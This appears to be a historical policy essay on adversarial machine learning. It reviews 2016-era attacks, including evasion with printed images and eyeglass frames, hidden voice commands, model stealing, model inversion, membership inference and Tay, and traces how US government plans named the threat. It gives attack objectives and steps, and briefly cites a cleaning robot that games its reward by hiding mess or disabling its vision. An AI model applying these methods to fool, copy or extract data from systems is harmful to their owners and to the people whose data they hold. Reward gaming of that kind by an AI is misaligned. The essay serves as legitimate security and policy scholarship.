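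In all these tests the researchers attacked models that they had set up in their own accounts on real services. The task was easy, and the changes to the images were visible, at up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Any wrong answer counted as a success. Papernot and colleagues also trained their own classifier for 43 kinds of road sign and attacked it, and it misclassified 64% to 69% of the altered images. To use this attack against a car, someone would have to alter the sign itself so that the car's camera produced the right pixels.

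### Printed photographs and eyeglass frames

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether an adversarial example still works when printed on paper. They had full knowledge of the target, Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They altered photographs, printed them beside the originals on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light. A program then cropped each picture and passed it to the network. They did not adapt the attack to the camera.

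Besides the gradient sign method, which takes a single step, they tried attacks that take many small ones. The most ambitious aims for the category that the network considers least likely, so that a dog might become an aeroplane:

xₙ₊₁ = clip[xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y_least))]

α is one brightness level out of 255, and "clip" keeps every pixel within ε levels of the original. The table shows the network's accuracy on 102 randomly chosen images for each attack, with ε = 16, where a person sees at most slight noise.

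| Attack | Original file | Photo of original | Altered file | Photo of altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many steps, away from the right answer | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely answer | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that almost always fooled the network with digital files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed, because its changes were finer and the process removed most of them. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using the one-step method could expect about two thirds of the photographed images to fool the network. That is correct, but the network also misclassified a fifth of the photographs of unaltered images, so the attack itself accounts for about 43 percentage points. An attacker can raise the success rate by choosing which images to print.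 When Kurakin and colleagues used only images that had already fooled the network with at least 80% confidence as files, the one-step method succeeded on 94.9% of the photographs.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with six images, but attacks that took no account of printing failed because the printer destroyed the changes. Attacks designed around the printer and camera often reduced accuracy to zero. The 2016 experiment is therefore good evidence that an unadapted attack can survive printing, but an attacker could not rely on this with other equipment. A version of the 2016 paper revised after 25 October 2016 also describes printed images fooling an image-recognition app on a phone, without the attacker having access to the target.

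In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face-recognition network every time by altering a whole face in a digital image, changing each pixel by an average of 1.7 brightness levels. Printing and scanning such a change introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would swamp it. They therefore made large changes to a small area, the front of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the image. These changes are visible, but they don't look like an attack because people commonly wear glasses.

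To impersonate a person t, the attacker looks for the colouring r of the frames that minimises

Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the attacker, so the frames work for more than one pose. TV(r) measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, and keeping it low produces smooth patches, which a camera can capture. NPS(r) is high for colours that the printer cannot reproduce. κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two terms. During the search, the program also shifts and tilts the frames slightly, because real glasses move on the nose. Someone who only wants to avoid recognition uses the same procedure to make their own name as unlikely as possible.

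Three of the researchers printed frames on photo paper, at about $0.22 a pair, and stuck them to real glasses. They avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of the images, although one researcher needed larger frames to fool one of the two networks. Impersonation was much less predictable. The last column of the table shows how often it worked when the system accepted only matches above a set confidence level.

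| Wearer | Person impersonated | People the network knew | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | A male colleague, 24 | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

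The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression, conditions closer to those at a door with a camera than on a street. Sharif and colleagues knew the networks' weights in these tests, but they also report a separate impersonation attack on a commercial system whose internals they did not know.

### Commands hidden in noise

Phones that listen for spoken commands accept them from any source within earshot, including a loudspeaker or a video. The owner would normally notice a strange voice telling the phone to open a web page. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cocaine Noodles*, showed that an attacker could distort a command so that people took it for noise but a phone still recognised it. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, then tested this attack in more realistic conditions and added a stronger one.

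Speech recognition starts by cutting sound into short slices and reducing each slice to a few numbers that describe its main frequencies. An attacker who knows nothing else about the system can do the same to a recorded command and then rebuild a sound from those numbers. The rebuilt sound keeps roughly the information the machine uses but loses much of what people need to understand the words. The attacker plays it to a phone, adjusts the conversion settings if the phone fails to recognise the command, and distorts the sound further if a person can still make it out.

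Carlini and colleagues played three such commands to an iPhone and an Android phone about three metres away, with background noise such as that of a shopping mall or a casino. They also paid people online to write down what they heard. The phones recognised 60% of the distorted commands and 85% of the clear ones, while people understood 41% of the distorted commands and 81% of the clear ones. The attack succeeded with "OK Google", which the phones recognised 95% of the time and listeners understood 22% of the time. It failed with "call 911", which the phones recognised 40% of the time and listeners understood 94% of the time, more often than they understood the clear version. The researchers had thought this command unintelligible, but that is hard to judge for someone who already knows the words. No command worked from more than 3.5 metres away.

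The stronger attack requires full knowledge of the recogniser, in this case the open-source program CMU Sphinx. It starts from the sequence of speech sounds in the command and searches for any noise that Sphinx would match to that sequence. Natural speech may spend a dozen slices on each sound, but the attack uses about four, because duration matters less to the program than to people. Loudspeakers distort the result, so the attacker's computer played each slice, recorded it and corrected for the difference, repeating this 50 times. One command, "okay google, take a picture", took 32 hours to make. From half a metre away, Sphinx recognised it 82 times out of 100. People tried 377 times to write down commands made this way, and got the meaning right once.

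Carlini and colleagues knew of no device with a defence against hidden commands. They proposed several defences, including a detector that identified their own attacks with 99.8% accuracy. In their paper, presented in August 2016, they also wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had fooled image recognition with a physical object. Kurakin and colleagues had already done this with printed photographs and posted their results the month before.

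### Copying a model for a few cents

Some companies let customers pay to query a model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The customer receives the model's answers but can't see the model itself. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that the customer could often reconstruct the model from those answers. They wanted a copy that gave the same answers as the original for every input, whereas the substitute in Papernot and colleagues' attack only had to resemble the target well enough for adversarial examples to transfer.

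The easiest target is logistic regression, a common model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The services returned this probability to many decimal places, and undoing the conversion gives a plain linear equation:

log[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] = w·x + β

With d inputs there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough. Suppose a model has two inputs, so three queries will recover it. The query (0, 0) returns 0.5, and log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so β = 0. The query (1, 0) returns 0.731, which gives w₁ = 1, and (0, 1) returns 0.119, which gives w₂ = −2. On the data sets that Tramèr and colleagues used, models of this kind took 41 queries on average. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner collected, so the copy may cost far less than the original.

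Small neural networks produce equations with no exact solution, but an attacker can approximate one. Copying a network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Decision trees, which ask a series of questions about the input, need a different method. The confidence value identifies the path taken through the tree, so the attacker changes one part of the input at a time and checks whether the value changes. This method was used to copy the credit model on the BigML platform. Copying a model of handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07.

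An obvious remedy is to return only the label, but the attack still works with more queries. For two-category linear models, a method based on Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as without the remedy. A different method produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs after an average of 827 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked only models in their own accounts, and told the companies about the attacks in February 2016. The models were small even for the time, so the results do not show that anyone could copy a large image-recognition network this cheaply. An attacker can also use a copied model to carry out other attacks. A spammer with a copy of a filter can test messages against it in private, and a copy makes it easier to extract information about people.

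### Faces, genes and hospital records

Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014, with a model that recommends warfarin doses. Given a patient's dose and some basic facts about the patient, they used the model to guess genetic markers. In 2015 they turned to face recognition. If fᵢ(x) is the model's confidence that image x shows person i, the attacker looks for

x_best = the image x that maximises fᵢ(x)

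According to Tramèr and colleagues, reconstructing one recognisable face without access to the model's internals took about 20,600 queries, and reconstructing all 40 people the model could recognise would have taken around 800,000. They instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computer. The pictures looked the same as those made with the original model.

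Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, disputed how much of what model inversion reveals is a leak. If a model has learned that a visible trait correlates with a genetic one, anyone can use that correlation to guess the genes of someone whose data was not used to train it. The owner cannot prevent this without making the model useless, because the model was built to learn such correlations. Inversion also recovers what is typical of a category, not an actual record. This distinction matters less in face recognition, where each category is one person.

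They therefore turned to membership inference, the narrower question of whether a given record was in the training data. Their attack uses "shadow models", which the attacker trains on the same commercial service with similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, queries it with those records and with others, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of output. The attacker then applies that classifier to the target model's outputs.

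The main test used the shopping histories of 10,000 people. Each history showed which of 600 products a person had bought, and the target model sorted the histories into 100 shopping styles. When Google's service had trained the model, 94% of the records that the attack identified as training data were correctly identified, for the median style. The figure was 74% for Amazon's service, and guessing would give 50%. The attack on Google's model still reached 90% when Shokri and colleagues had no real data for the shadow models and instead generated synthetic data by querying the target. For a model that predicted a patient's main procedure from Texas hospital records, the figure was above 70% for half of the procedures.

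The 94% figure depends on a test in which half of the candidates were in the training data. It implies that the attack wrongly flagged about 6% of the others. If only one candidate in 100 had been in the data, about 14% of the flagged records would have been correct. The attack is therefore a greater threat to someone the attacker already has reason to suspect was in the data than to a random member of the public.

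### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users set out to make it offensive, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. The company apologised publicly and blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness in the system, but did not explain the weakness.

The attack on Tay was at most partly poisoning, although it is often cited as an example. The chatbot would repeat a phrase if a user told it to, and users produced some of its worst messages this way, without corrupting any training data. Other messages seemed to come from things Tay had picked up in earlier conversations, which would be poisoning of a system in public use. Microsoft published too little to establish how many messages were of each kind. The incident is still strong evidence that ordinary people will attack a learning system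 just for amusement, which laboratory work could not show.

### Two defences

Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, reduced errors in their tests. Papernot and colleagues later tried it against their substitute attack, using a digit classifier they had trained themselves. The table shows how often altered digits fooled the classifier for different sizes of change in training and in the attack.

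| Change in training | Change in attack | Attack using the classifier's own gradient | Attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training on large changes worked well against attacks of the same size. Training on small changes gave a misleading result, in which an attacker who could see the classifier did worse than one who could not. The training had flattened the classifier's gradient near ordinary images, so an attacker could no longer use it to find changes that caused errors. The classifier still got many altered images wrong, and an attacker could find them using the gradient of a substitute model. Papernot and colleagues called this effect gradient masking.

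Defensive distillation, which Papernot and other colleagues had proposed, turned out to have the same flaw. It changes the last stage of a network, which turns a score zᵢ for each category into a probability, by dividing every score by a "temperature" T:

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities, for instance 80% "seven" and 20% "one". A second network of the same design then learns from these softer labels at the same temperature. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is in use. The softer labels were meant to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. In the first tests, the success rate of attacks fell from about 95% to 0.5%.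 In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (19 July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that defensive distillation also stopped the gradient sign method.

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made small changes to a standard attack and fooled a distilled digit classifier on 96.4% of images. In August, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explained more fully why earlier attacks had failed. A network trained at T = 100 learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, which offsets the division by T. If an ordinary network gives two categories scores of 3 and 1, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. The distilled network gives them scores of 300 and 100. At T = 1 the second probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient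 then becomes zero too, which stopped the earlier attacks.

Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with the scores themselves. Their attack looks for the change δ that minimises

size of δ + c · max(0, largest other score − score of the target category)

The second term reaches zero once the network outputs the answer the attacker wants, and c sets its weight. They ran the attack with three measures of the change's size: the number of pixels changed, the overall length of the change, and the largest change to any pixel. It succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. They judged that the defence added almost no value. It raised the average length of the change from 1.76 to 2.2 for digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 for small colour photographs, increases an attacker could easily accept.

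They noted that the failure is less surprising if adversarial examples come from the near-linearity of networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, rather than from blind spots. They also concluded that a defence that stops every published attack may fail against the next one, because a failed attack shows only that this attack failed. They recommended testing any new defence against their attack and checking whether adversarial examples made for an undefended network transfer to the defended one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) records that the attack later got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

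### What an official could have known on 1 October 2016

All the results in this table were public by that date, although finding some of them required reading computer security conference papers. "Real service" means researchers attacked a commercial product, using their own models or devices.

| Date | What had happened | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2004 | Spammers were adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones to get past filters | Attack in use |
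| 2008 | Nelson and colleagues ruined a spam filter by controlling 1% of its training mail | Laboratory |
| 2013–2014 | Invisible changes fooled image recognition, and some of them transferred between networks | Laboratory |
| 2014–2015 | Fredrikson and colleagues inferred genetic markers and reconstructed faces from models | Laboratory |
| February 2016 | Papernot and colleagues fooled a remote classifier using only its labels | Real service |
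| March 2016 | Twitter users made Tay abusive | Attack in use |
| July 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues fooled image recognition with printed photographs | Laboratory |
| August 2016 | Carlini and colleagues gave phones commands that many listeners could not understand | Real service |
| August 2016 | Tramèr and colleagues copied models from Amazon and BigML | Real service |
| August 2016 | Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation | Laboratory |

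The attacks in use were crude and required no knowledge of gradients. Researchers carried out the sophisticated ones, either on their own property or on online services whose companies they informed. An official could reasonably have concluded that the attacks were feasible and that no complete defence existed, but had little basis for estimating how often criminals or foreign governments would use them. Two results that later readers associate with this period came slightly too late to inform that judgement. *Accessorize to a Crime* appeared on 24 October, and Shokri and colleagues' work on membership inference came out the same month.

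## How the White House came to name the threat in October 2016

In mid-October 2016 the White House released two documents about artificial intelligence from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) set priorities for federally funded research. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was a broader companion report on regulation, jobs, safety and defence.

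The research plan has one sentence on adversarial machine learning, in a paragraph under the heading "Securing against attacks". The council named the people who worked on the plan and listed its sources, but did not say who proposed that sentence or why. Its origin has to be inferred from its wording and the events of the preceding months.

### An earlier plan for cybersecurity

Federal officials had written about attacks on machine learning at least once before, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). A law of December 2014 required the plan, and a group from several agencies wrote it under Gregory Shannon of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It went to Congress with a letter dated 5 February 2016, though the group had called it "this 2015 plan" in the text. The government's data catalogue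 lists it as part of the President's Cybersecurity National Action Plan.

Almost all of the cybersecurity plan concerns conventional software and networks, but two sentences mention attacks on machine learning. In a chapter on recovering from attacks, the group wrote that autonomous systems would have to respond to intrusions with little or no human help. It added that adversaries "might co-opt or exploit autonomous functions, and the machine learning that underlies ...". A later chapter lists "manipulation of machine learning algorithms" among the research challenges for autonomous systems.

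The group did not explain how such manipulation would work. None of its research targets for the next 15 years concerned attacks on machine learning. One target was to use data analysis to distinguish malicious activity from authorised users' normal behaviour. The chapter on detection warned that criminals disguise malicious software to get past detectors that look for known patterns, and recommended research on detectors that look for unusual behaviour. It did not warn that an adversary can fool a detector that learns, although researchers had been publishing attacks on learning filters since 2004.

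### Workshops and public comments

The White House began its work on AI policy on 3 May 2016, when it announced a series of workshops and a new subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of NIST, the federal standards agency. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Department of Education, the Social Security Administration, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

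Officials then held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the workshop on safety and control, the one closest to the subject of attacks, in Pittsburgh on 28 June. The summary of that workshop in the companion report does not mention attackers.

According to that summary, speakers worried about systems that leave the "closed world" of the laboratory and meet situations nobody planned for. They thought AI developers could learn from the people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued that because the algorithms are opaque, the best protection is extensive testing. He said developers should list many bad outcomes and design tests to rule them out. This is sensible advice for preventing accidents, but it is less useful against an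 attacker, who can look for an outcome missing from the list.

Several speakers mentioned *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues had put online that month. Amodei also spoke at the workshop. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways in which an AI system can go wrong:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
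- It earns its reward for a tidy room by hiding the mess or disabling its own vision.
- It throws away something that belongs to someone, because people can't check every decision it makes.
- It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- It applies habits learned on factory floors to an office, where they are dangerous.

Nobody in these examples is trying to make the robot fail. The office example is the closest to an adversarial attack, because the robot makes mistakes in conditions unlike those it learned from, and attackers also look for mistakes in such conditions. But in the paper's example, the conditions are different only because the robot has changed workplaces.

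The Office of Science and Technology Policy also asked the public for comments in June, with a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words. The White House (2016) published the 161 responses on 6 September. One respondent was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of highly capable AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the outcome "very promising", but it singled out a passage about research on long-term capabilities. In the companion report, officials summarised the comments mainly as advice against broad regulation of AI.

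The research plan lists the comments among its sources, along with federal agencies, public meetings, published work and a survey of agencies that fund information technology research. A respondent may well have raised adversarial attacks, but the paragraph on attacks cites none of the comments, and nothing else in the plan connects it to one.

### The people who wrote the research plan

On 15 June the AI subcommittee ordered a national plan for AI research. The plan was to set clear priorities, focus on areas where companies were unlikely to invest, and address the supply of trained researchers. A task force took on the work. Its co-chairs were Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

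Of the twelve chairs and members listed in the AI research plan, five worked in defence, intelligence or homeland security, including one from the National Security Agency and one from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). A sixth, Gregory Shannon, had led the work on the cybersecurity plan, to which the paragraph on attacks refers readers for more detail. Shannon is therefore the most direct link between the two documents. But another 17 people helped to write, edit and review the AI plan, and the council did not record who worked on which passage.

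Federal agencies could also have learned about attacks from the research they paid for. The companion report names DARPA, the NSF, the National Institutes of Health, the Office of Naval Research and IARPA as the main supporters of unclassified AI research, on which the government spent about $1.1 billion in 2015. Ananthram Swami, who worked with Papernot on fooling remote classifiers through their answers, was at the US Army Research Laboratory, which also helped to fund that work. A funding agency may hear about an attack from a grant proposal or a progress report long before the paper appears at a conference. It is plausible that the plan's writers learned of the threat this way, but no document confirms it. Federally funded research also can't have been the only source of knowledge about attacks, since researchers at Google produced several of the best-known ones.

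While the task force was at work, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge on 4 August. Teams entered programs that had to find and repair flaws in software without human help. Both White House documents use the contest as an example of AI defending computers. The flaws were in ordinary software, so the contest did not test attacks on machine learning, but it made the cybersecurity plan's concern more concrete. If a program defends a network by itself, no one may be watching to notice that an attacker has fooled it.

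### "Securing against attacks", phrase by phrase

The research plan discusses the threat in a six-sentence paragraph that starts on page 29. The task force wrote that AI in critical systems must be able to handle accidents and should also be secure against "a wide range of intentional cyber attacks". Security engineers have to understand both a system's weaknesses and the people who might attack it. The cybersecurity plan covers most of the research needs, but some risks are specific to AI.

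The fourth sentence gives adversarial machine learning as an example of "one key research area" and lists three ways of compromising an AI system. The last two sentences discuss using AI for defense and give the Cyber Grand Challenge as the example. The table compares the wording of the fourth sentence with attacks that were public by then.

| Wording in the plan | Closest known attack | How well it fits |
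|---|---|---|
| "contaminating" training data | Poisoning, such as the attack by Nelson and colleagues on a spam filter in 2008 | Well |
| "modifying algorithms" | Tampering with a model or its code | Poorly, because the phrase is vague |
| "subtle changes to an object" | Evasion, such as the printed photographs of Kurakin and colleagues in July 2016 | Well, although they altered pictures of objects |
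| "prosthetics that spoof facial recognition systems" | Masks or other disguises, or the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues | Uncertain |

"Modifying algorithms" is the hardest phrase to explain. The leading attacks of the previous twelve years used the training data, the inputs or the model's answers and did not change the algorithm. Rewriting the algorithm usually requires breaking into the computer first, which is conventional hacking. The task force may have meant tampering with models before other people download them. It may also have adapted the phrase from the cybersecurity plan's similar and equally vague "manipulation of machine learning algorithms."

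Parker (2018), the task force's co-chair, later described the problem differently. In *An Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to cybersecurity researchers, she repeated the plan's three methods but left out the prosthetics. Her next slide, on broader research challenges, used the field's usual terms, "data poisoning attacks" and "adversarial examples". Its third item was the exploitation of flaws in the design of a system's goals, and it did not include modified algorithms.

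The phrase about objects comes closest to the newest research. By writing about objects instead of image files, the task force recognised that the problem could matter outside a computer. The evidence for this was still limited in October 2016 and came mainly from printed photographs.

The task force was also cautious about how serious the problem was. It described a field that "explores the degree to which" attackers can compromise AI systems, treating the question as open. For digital images, Carlini and Wagner had largely answered it in August with an attack that never failed in their tests.

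All three methods in the plan make a system give wrong answers. The paragraph does not cover attacks that steal a model or reveal facts about the people in its training data, although researchers had already demonstrated both. The omission matters because elsewhere, in a chapter on data, the task force urged the government to share more of its datasets with researchers. It warned that removing names and other identifying details may not fully protect privacy, but did not mention that a model trained on the data can also reveal some of it.

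The paragraph also omits transferability, so a reader could easily assume that an attacker needs inside access and that keeping a model secret is a good defence. It does not mention who might carry out such attacks or how often. Although 165 words could hardly cover everything, one more sentence would have been enough to mention theft and secrecy.

### The prosthetics

The prosthetics example has no footnote. It may be based on the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues, although their paper appeared on 24 October and the letter at the front of the plan is dated 13 October. An official could have heard about the work in advance, since three of the paper's four authors were at Carnegie Mellon, which had co-hosted the workshop in June. But no document shows that anyone on the task force knew about the glasses.

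The wording doesn't fit the glasses well either. A prosthetic is an artificial body part, so the word suggests a mask or a false nose. Using a mask to get past face recognition predates the adversarial example and works differently. A realistic mask of another person's face may fool a human guard as well as a computer, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about how the system was trained. A mask also isn't a "subtle" change. If the task force had masks in mind, its example illustrated a different kind of attack from the one it was describing. The source of the example remains unknown.

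### One paragraph among many

The research plan is about 40 pages long and has seven strategies. The paragraph on attacks is in Strategy 4 (pages 27 to 30), which covers the safety and security of AI systems. Strategy 4 begins with four reasons why AI systems may be unsafe, none of which involves an attacker. The systems may work in surroundings too complex to test fully, they may learn unexpected behaviour after release, their programmers may specify the wrong goals, and their users may behave unpredictably.

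The task force then called for more investment in five areas: explaining what AI systems do, building trust, checking that systems meet their specifications and their users' needs, securing them against attacks, and long-term safety. The section on long-term safety covers how to keep AI systems faithful to their designers' goals if they can one day rewrite their own software. The executive summary describes Strategy 4 in terms of reliability and trust, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that people can deliberately fool AI systems.

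Some of the remedies in Strategy 4 work much better against accidents than against attacks. The task force suggested that AI systems might need to detect when they are operating outside their normal range. Its example was a program NASA used on the space shuttle and the International Space Station, which learns what normal sensor readings look like and flags unusual ones. This can catch a failing valve, but an attacker who understands the detector may deliberately produce readings that look normal. Biggio and colleagues had done something similar in 2013 by making malicious files resemble harmless ones.

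The plan also gave no agency a task. It called for "additional investments" in AI safety and security without specifying an amount. According to its covering letter, it does not define research agendas for individual agencies, which would continue to follow their own missions and budgets. The first of its two recommendations was to develop a framework for putting the plan into practice. An agency could therefore cite the plan to support funding research on adversarial attacks, but was not required to fund any.

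A separate strategy on standards and testing could have addressed the concern in more detail. In it, the task force listed ten subjects that needed standards, including security, privacy and the robustness of a system's performance. It also listed qualities that engineers should learn to measure, such as accuracy, explainability, unintended bias and economic impact. The second list omitted resistance to deliberate attack, although researchers had for years measured it as the share of altered inputs that fool a model.

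### The companion report

The companion report cites one of the central papers on adversarial examples but does not present them as a security problem or explain that an attacker can choose when a model fails. In an introduction to machine learning, officials warned that even the best models "can fail in unpredictable ways". Their example was an image that looks like random noise to a person but that a model confidently labels as a particular object. The footnote cites the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which is mainly about small, deliberate changes to real pictures.

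The chapter on cybersecurity is mostly about using AI to defend networks, but one paragraph recommends protecting AI itself with "sound cybersecurity controls" to keep data and functions intact, protect privacy and confidentiality, and keep systems available. Such controls can make it harder to poison a database, but they do not stop evasion attacks.

The same paragraph quotes the February cybersecurity plan, but only the phrase "sustainably secure systems development and operation", which describes a goal for software and hardware in general. Officials could have quoted one of the plan's two sentences about attacks on machine learning instead.

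Recommendation 22, which comes closer to the subject, is that agencies working on AI should consult cybersecurity specialists, inside and outside government, about how to make AI systems "secure and resilient to intelligent adversaries". That phrase could cover adversarial attacks, but it applies equally well to ordinary hacking. The term "adversarial machine learning" does not appear in the companion report's summary, in its chapters on safety and security, or in any of its 23 recommendations. The research plan does name the problem, but it gives no agency a task.

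Surprisingly, the report also leaves out Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the year's most public example of people deliberately misusing a learning system. Its chapter on safety instead describes a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, an error no one intended. Strategy 4 of the research plan doesn't mention Tay either.

The safety chapter also contains an unexamined conflict between openness and security. Officials suggested that developers could publish some or all of a system's technical details so that outsiders could examine how it behaves. They accepted that developers might withhold proprietary or private information, but did not mention that published details also help a white-box attacker.

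At least one early news story shared the report's emphasis. *White House report outlines role of artificial intelligence in boosting cybersecurity* (Higgins, 2016) began with the benefits of AI for cybersecurity and then mentioned security concerns. The story appeared on 12 October, the day before a White House conference in Pittsburgh on the technologies of the next 50 years.

### Why 2016

The growing use of AI and the government's existing work on cybersecurity best explain the timing. The debate about AI safety probably helped determine where the paragraph appeared. The attack papers of 2016 may have influenced its details, but they cannot have started the concern.

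The growing use of AI is the best-documented cause. Before 2016 the United States had no national plan for AI research that could have named the threat. Officials said they now wanted one because machine learning was improving quickly. According to the companion report, the best system's error rate on a well-known image recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with 5% for people. The task force expected AI to spread further and wanted assurance that systems were safe and secure before they came into widespread use. This explains why there was a plan and why it had a strategy on safety and security, but not why the task force chose adversarial machine learning in particular. President Obama's coming departure from office in January 2017 may also have affected the timing, but neither document gives that as a reason.

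The influence of cybersecurity is partly documented. The paragraph describes its subject as "cyber attacks", refers to the cybersecurity plan and ends with a hacking contest. The leader of that plan also sat on the task force. One can reasonably infer that Shannon or another security official proposed the paragraph, but nothing on record confirms it.

The debate about AI safety clearly influenced Strategy 4 of the research plan, which cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a paper on research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The second paper grew out of an open letter organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. The last three headings of Strategy 4 follow a very similar order: verification and validation, security against attacks, and long-term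 safety. The task force may have borrowed this structure, which already included a section on security where a paragraph on attacks would fit. That would also explain why the paragraph comes directly before a discussion of AI systems that rewrite themselves.

In the companion report, officials also argued that the best way to prepare for the speculative dangers of highly intelligent machines was to work on "current security, privacy, and safety risks". People who disagreed about the long term could therefore support the same research in the short term. The officials gave this as a general reason for such work and did not apply it to adversarial attacks.

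The new attacks of 2016 were probably not the main reason for the paragraph, although many appeared while the task force was writing. Shannon's group wrote about the manipulation of machine learning in a document it dated to 2015, before researchers had fooled a remote classifier using the labels it returned, printed an adversarial example or copied a commercial model. The paragraph cites no attack papers, and its only footnote is to the Cyber Grand Challenge. Researchers had written about both contaminated data and subtly altered images by 2013. But officials wrote only of "manipulation" in 2015, and by October 2016 they could name the field and correctly describe two of its main attacks. Someone involved in the plan had probably read some of the research in between, or spoken to the people who did it.

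## What American defence and intelligence advisers warned of, 2016 to 2018

American military advisers expected enemies to try to deceive machines, just as armies have always tried to deceive each other. The Pentagon cleared the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) for publication in June 2016, four months before the White House released its research plan. The board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, had finished gathering evidence in August 2015, before researchers fooled a remote classifier or printed an adversarial example.

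The board studied autonomy, which it defined as a system's ability to choose between courses of action by itself to reach a goal. A machine that only follows fixed rules is automated, not autonomous. An autonomous system may use machine learning but doesn't have to, so many of the attacks the board worried about did not involve it.

### An enemy who wants the machine to fail

The board expected companies to develop much of the technology the military needed, but not to protect it against an opponent. A company can arrange a warehouse to suit its robots and leave the difficult cases to people, but a military force has to work in surroundings it did not choose, where people may be unable to help and someone is trying to make the machine fail. The board wrote that commercial designers rarely plan for such an opponent. Even with self-driving cars and delivery drones on the way, systems in use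 did "not yet face a motivated adversary".

The board's claim was too broad. Spammers had been attacking learning filters for more than a decade, and the board's own examples of commercial success include programs that detect card fraud and a Google system that blocks account hijackers. The board admitted elsewhere that cyberspace was a "notorious counter example". Its claim is more convincing for robots and vehicles.

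The board's main remedy was the red team, an independent group that attacks its own side's system as an enemy would. The team should start by attacking simulations of an early design with missiles, jamming and subtler methods, such as sending false signals to sensors. It should attack again in more detailed simulations as the design matures. The board wanted this to continue after the system enters service because it expected some weaknesses to go unnoticed until then.

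The board also hoped that a red team working on American systems would discover how to defeat an enemy's systems "without direct access to the article". Researchers were exploiting transferability in much the same way. The board did not add that an enemy could use the same method against American systems, although it stressed elsewhere that the technology was on sale around the world.

### Spoofed sensors and "mis-trained" machines

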